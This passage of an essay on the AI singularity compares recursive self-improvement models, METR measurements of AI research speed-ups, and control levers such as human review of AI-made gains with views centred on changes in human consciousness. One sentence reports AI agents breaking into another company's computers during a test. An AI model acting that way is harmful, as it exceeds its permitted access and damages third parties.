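Slowing is now better if p is above one half, so this game does have a tipping point. Near it, a small gain in trust could change what both companies do. The signatories' request makes most sense if they think they are in a situation like this. Reliable ways to check what a rival is doing would raise p without anyone having to slow down first.

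In both games, the laboratories may say publicly that they would like to slow down but can't do it alone. Only an offer they can check would show which game they are in. If every competitor agreed to verified limits and a laboratory still refused, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it.

By early October 2026 there was no clear sign of a tipping point. The number of signatures rose from 1,134 at launch to 1,324 by Willison's count, an increase of 17%. That is too small to be a cascade, although the organisers had gathered most of the support before publishing and only employees of AI companies could sign. No binding international limit existed, and the longest delays had followed incidents or government restrictions.

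Shared awareness within the industry did change. An engineer who had worried in private could now see that more than a thousand colleagues, including the heads of rival projects, were willing to voice the same worry in public. This could matter a great deal if the laboratories are near the threshold in the second game, because each now has more reason to think the others would slow down too. Even then, only a small group of specialists would have changed their expectations, and most people would know about it only from the news.

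## How the view compares with technical accounts of takeoff

The employees who signed the July letter were worried about a loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. If the loop is strong enough, machines could overtake people at everything while people went on thinking much as they do now. The technical account therefore conflicts directly with primacy, the claim that the singularity is mainly a change in human minds.

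### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's idea a careful form, which Heylighen later answered with his brain in a vat. Chalmers calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

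1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Chalmers also adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

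Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, and engineers who can simulate a machine closely enough can reproduce what it does. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. So his singularity, unlike the one Teilhard hoped for, doesn't require a new kind of experience.

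The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods can't be extended. Parents don't have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, and a more accurate simulation of a brain is only a more faithful copy of the same intelligence. But engineers can usually extend machine learning by improving the algorithm or training the system for longer. Today's leading systems all use machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

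The third premise repeats Good's step from one generation of machines to the next. This relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. That is true, but it doesn't show that the next step will be as easy as the last.

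The argument requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it, so intelligence need not be a single quantity. Chalmers finds such a rise more plausible for science than for happiness, and he suggests that wisdom may not keep up either. Machine ability might therefore explode without a matching growth in wisdom, which is what Russell most wanted.

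Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. Most people might turn against building AI, governments might prevent it, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was not in its interests.

### The loop in AI research

Chalmers left open how strong the loop is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to estimate it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

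Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency in 12 months, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If the better models double how much research the company can do each month, the next doubling takes 12 months again. The table shows what happens if the models increase monthly research by less or more than that.

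| Research per month after each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, as in the growth equation with φ above 1, though in practice something would stop the growth before then.

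Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. By their estimate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about four and a half points. Each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that each point actually raises it by about 9%, which corresponds to the first row of the table. AI research has not slowed down as it does in that row, because companies have been doubling or tripling their staff and roughly tripling their chips every year.

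The 9% figure is very rough. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had quadrupled their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points of progress since February 2025. They think the engineers probably exaggerated, in which case the true gain is lower. But the figure is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the earliest. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

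Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that potential increase that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the effects die away.

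A loop that includes thousands of human researchers can cross this threshold, and a fully automated one can stay below it if most of its ideas fail their tests, so the threshold is not a level of intelligence. The change at the threshold is continuous, as it is in a random network when the average number of links per person passes one, and the people running the loop might not notice it for some time. R can also fall below 1 again as good ideas within the current approach run out.

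Several companies can cross the threshold together. Suppose each gain at either of two firms leads to 0.6 times as much further gain at that firm and 0.6 times as much at its rival, which copies the idea. Neither firm reaches the threshold of 1 on its own, but together they reach 1.2. This is the closest the technical account comes to Heylighen's network, though the network in the technical account could consist of just two firms and leave out nearly everyone else.

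### Why chips and experiments may limit the loop

AI researchers have to test their ideas, however many they have, and the tests need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only about 10% for the final training of its models. If researchers can't replace experiments with more thinking, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Better researchers might choose experiments more wisely or run them on a smaller scale, but the one attempt to measure how far thinking can replace computing power was inconclusive.

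Another limit is that a loop may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by 45%. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the total would fall by only half, so progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

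Some better algorithms may also be worth using only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the initial stage of training have been improving by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. A company that automated its research without buying more chips might therefore gain less than past progress suggests. But researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected more chips every year, and they might look for other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

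*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The Decoder describes a METR experiment that fits this comparison. People had already made the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a late version, and they made only small contributions. People, too, needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1%, so by then few easy improvements were left for anyone.

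These limits need not be permanent. More capable AI can earn more money to buy more chips, though factories and power stations take years to build.

### Where measurement stands

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In January, using a new set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

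In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This matters for the loop because research includes deciding what is worth trying, and no program can immediately check whether that decision is right.

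A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

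In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. Naam also says that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. Staff still used the models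 mainly as assistants.

For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but said it was not confident of this.

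In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, published around the same time, put the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The two figures are compatible because the share of work that AI leads can rise sharply without a similar rise in overall pace, especially if people hand over the easiest work first.

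The pace could double even if the loop hasn't crossed the threshold. If each gain leads to further gains half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2, so a loop with half the necessary strength could eventually double the pace and then add nothing more. Zvi, however, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. To tell which reading is right, METR would have to repeat its study and check whether the speed-up keeps growing while staff and chips grow at a steady rate.

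Nobody has shown that the acceleration in the technical account is self-sustaining, but that account has a measured speed-up, a likely cause and a defined threshold. No study of chatbot users has yet found all three for a change in human thought.

### Can society keep pace?

Even if AI research accelerated on its own, the full effect might take decades to reach everyone else. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and reorganising work around those products. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until, decades later, they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules to slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

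The economic evidence so far seems to fit their argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. According to Newsroom America, the weak results on judgement tasks in METR's November update didn't surprise Kapoor.

One reply is that an AI company is the first user of its own models and can change its procedures within weeks, so the loop could run far ahead of hospitals, law firms and the rest of the economy. More capable systems might also do much of the work of fitting themselves into old organisations, which electric motors could not do. Some dangers also need very little adoption. For example, the AI agents that broke into another company's computers in July were taking part in a test rather than working for a customer.

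Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that AI developers also learn from how their systems perform in the world, and that this takes time. Their argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt that daily life will change overnight than as a reason to doubt that AI's abilities could grow very quickly inside a single lab.

### The two accounts side by side

| | Technical account | Changing-consciousness view |
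|---|---|---|
| What changes | The abilities of AI systems, including the ability to do AI research | How people think, experience and live together |
| What drives it | AI that speeds up AI research, along with money and chips | Evolution, communication technology, spiritual practice or expectations, depending on the writer |
| What researchers measure | Task length, test scores, algorithmic efficiency and the pace of progress | Reasoning scores, vocabulary, values and brain activity, with no agreed main measure |
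| Where the threshold lies | Where each gain leads to an equally large further gain | Unknown, except in special cases such as two linked brains under integrated information theory |
| How long it takes | Days to decades after human-level AI | Years for the early Russell, thousands of years for Teilhard |
| What people can do | Limit chips, test systems, keep human checks in the loop, agree on a pace | Educate, meditate, redesign networks and institutions, or resist |
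| What would refute it | AI does most AI research for years, yet progress doesn't speed up | Decades of repeated tests find only gradual changes in people, or none |

Both views are easier to refute when they predict change sooner. Chalmers allows centuries for his first premise, so nobody now alive could prove him wrong about it, whereas a prediction of self-sustaining acceleration by 2028 can be checked once that year ends. Similarly, Russell's prediction of a Wisdom Age within years is easier to test than Teilhard's Omega Point.

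### A laboratory that races ahead

Suppose that in 2028 one company automates all its AI research. Over the next two years its systems advance as much as the whole field did in the previous twenty, but the company keeps them to itself. People outside the company go to work, raise their children and use the same chatbots as before.

Good and Chalmers would call this an intelligence explosion, and Vinge would say the singularity had arrived if the systems were now more intelligent than people. Harvey would say that nothing essential had happened, because no human mind had changed. Someone who defines a singularity by its effect on human life could not yet say whether one had occurred.

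Daily life might be unchanged because the company was hiding something enormous, or because the explosion was less important than it looked. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. AI systems could become superhuman at making other AI systems more efficient while remaining poor at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. If so, even a supporter of the technical account should be less impressed by the explosion.

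But if the abilities were broad, the lack of change in the outside world would be a poor measure of their importance. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Hardly anybody's life changed that day, but it was one of the most important events of the decade because of what it made possible.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, suggests that an intelligence explosion might be hard to recognise from outside or from within. People outside would soon be unable to follow what the machines were doing, and minds running on the machines might not notice any acceleration if everything around them sped up equally. If he is right, the largest change in history might not feel like one to anybody at the time, so experience is an unreliable test of what the main event is.

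### Fifty years without better AI

Suppose that AI progress stops today but people keep using today's systems. Children grow up with chatbots that will talk with them for as long as they like, companies slowly reorganise their work, and couples ask an AI to settle their arguments. By 2076, most people remember, reason and see themselves in ways that their grandparents find strange.

On the technical account, there has been no singularity, because machines have not improved. Supporters of the changing-consciousness view could say that theirs had happened, but only if the change was abrupt. If each generation differed a little from the one before, this would be evidence of influence but not of abrupt change, as with the spread of literacy. Jedlička would also need evidence that people had stopped AI because they expected a technological singularity, since a halt caused by a shortage of chips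 would not be a social singularity in his sense.

In this case the change in people would be the main event, but largely because AI takeoff never happened. This is awkward support for the claim that the change in people matters most, because Russell and Harvey rely on technology that keeps accelerating, while the claim looks strongest if AI, at least, has stopped advancing.

If both changes continue, primacy is harder to defend. A system far more intelligent than people could transform human minds, protect them from further change or destroy them, so its arrival would matter a great deal even to someone who cared only about consciousness. A defender of primacy can fairly reply that causes are not always more important than their effects, since people value a vaccine for the lives it saves. But the defender has then accepted that the machine is the cause and that human experience depends on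 it.

### Words and facts

Part of the disagreement is about the word "singularity", and people can settle that part by saying which change they mean. AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much, according to AISafety.info. Writers also disagree about the term "recursive self-improvement". Ord uses it broadly, but according to the METR note on Cunningham's paper, others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or that needs no people.

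Other disagreements, including one about speed, would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Technical forecasters also disagree among themselves about speed. In August 2025, the median estimate of the chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among people with a strong forecasting record. METR's later findings at Anthropic might lead both groups to raise their estimates, but they concern a different measure at one company. Evidence from literacy and IQ scores suggests that a change in human minds usually takes generations to reach a whole population.

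A second disagreement is over whether people will remain necessary. Evans and Heylighen expect them to be part of any superhuman intelligence. Hutter thinks that if people extended their brains with machines, only the artificial part could keep growing, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. Chalmers likewise suspects that enhanced brains would be at most a first stage. Present evidence favours continued human involvement, since Anthropic's researchers still direct most of the work. But this is limited reassurance, because in Burtsev's model a loop that includes people can already have crossed the threshold, and those people may be contributing to its growth.

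The two sides also differ over whether inner change can guide the technology. Gidley thinks people can choose to develop themselves instead of relying on machines, and Russell once hoped that wisdom would arrive in time. If the loop takes only a few years, a change in values that spreads as slowly as literacy will come too late. But not everyone has to change, because a few hundred officials, executives and engineers could alter the course of AI development, and laws bind people whose values have stayed the same. Better judgement among decision-makers seems possible in the time available, together with enough shared awareness for them to act on it. To show that this had made a difference, someone would have to find a decision that changed because people's values changed, and not because of an accident, a cost or a court order.

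### How takeoff and society affect each other

The two accounts can be combined because AI companies need society's permission. They need land, electricity, investors and customers, and governments can withhold licences or ban exports. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that if progress still depends on more computing power, even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce the revenue that pays for that computing power. The training pauses of 2026 showed that companies can also stop on their own, at least for a few weeks.

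Campaigners who want to prevent an explosion, and not just delay it, would need to know which effect each kind of pressure would have. In Burtsev's simplest model, spending less on research slows progress but does not change R, so a self-amplifying loop remains self-amplifying. A rule that stops some AI-made improvements from passing into the next system lowers χ, and R with it. If human reviewers hold back 30% of the gains, an R of 1.3 falls to 0.91 and the amplification ends. Cutting the supply of chips might also weaken the loop if experiments are the bottleneck.

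Takeoff would change society in turn. Workers find it harder to adjust to a decade of change when it happens in one year, and courts and parliaments might still be dealing with one generation of AI when the next arrived. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political elites whose power rises temporarily could use it to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. Faster progress could therefore increase people's wish to slow AI down while reducing their ability to do it.

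Dependence on AI might also weaken the wish to pause it. Once a hospital can't run without the company's AI, its doctors may be the first to object to a pause.
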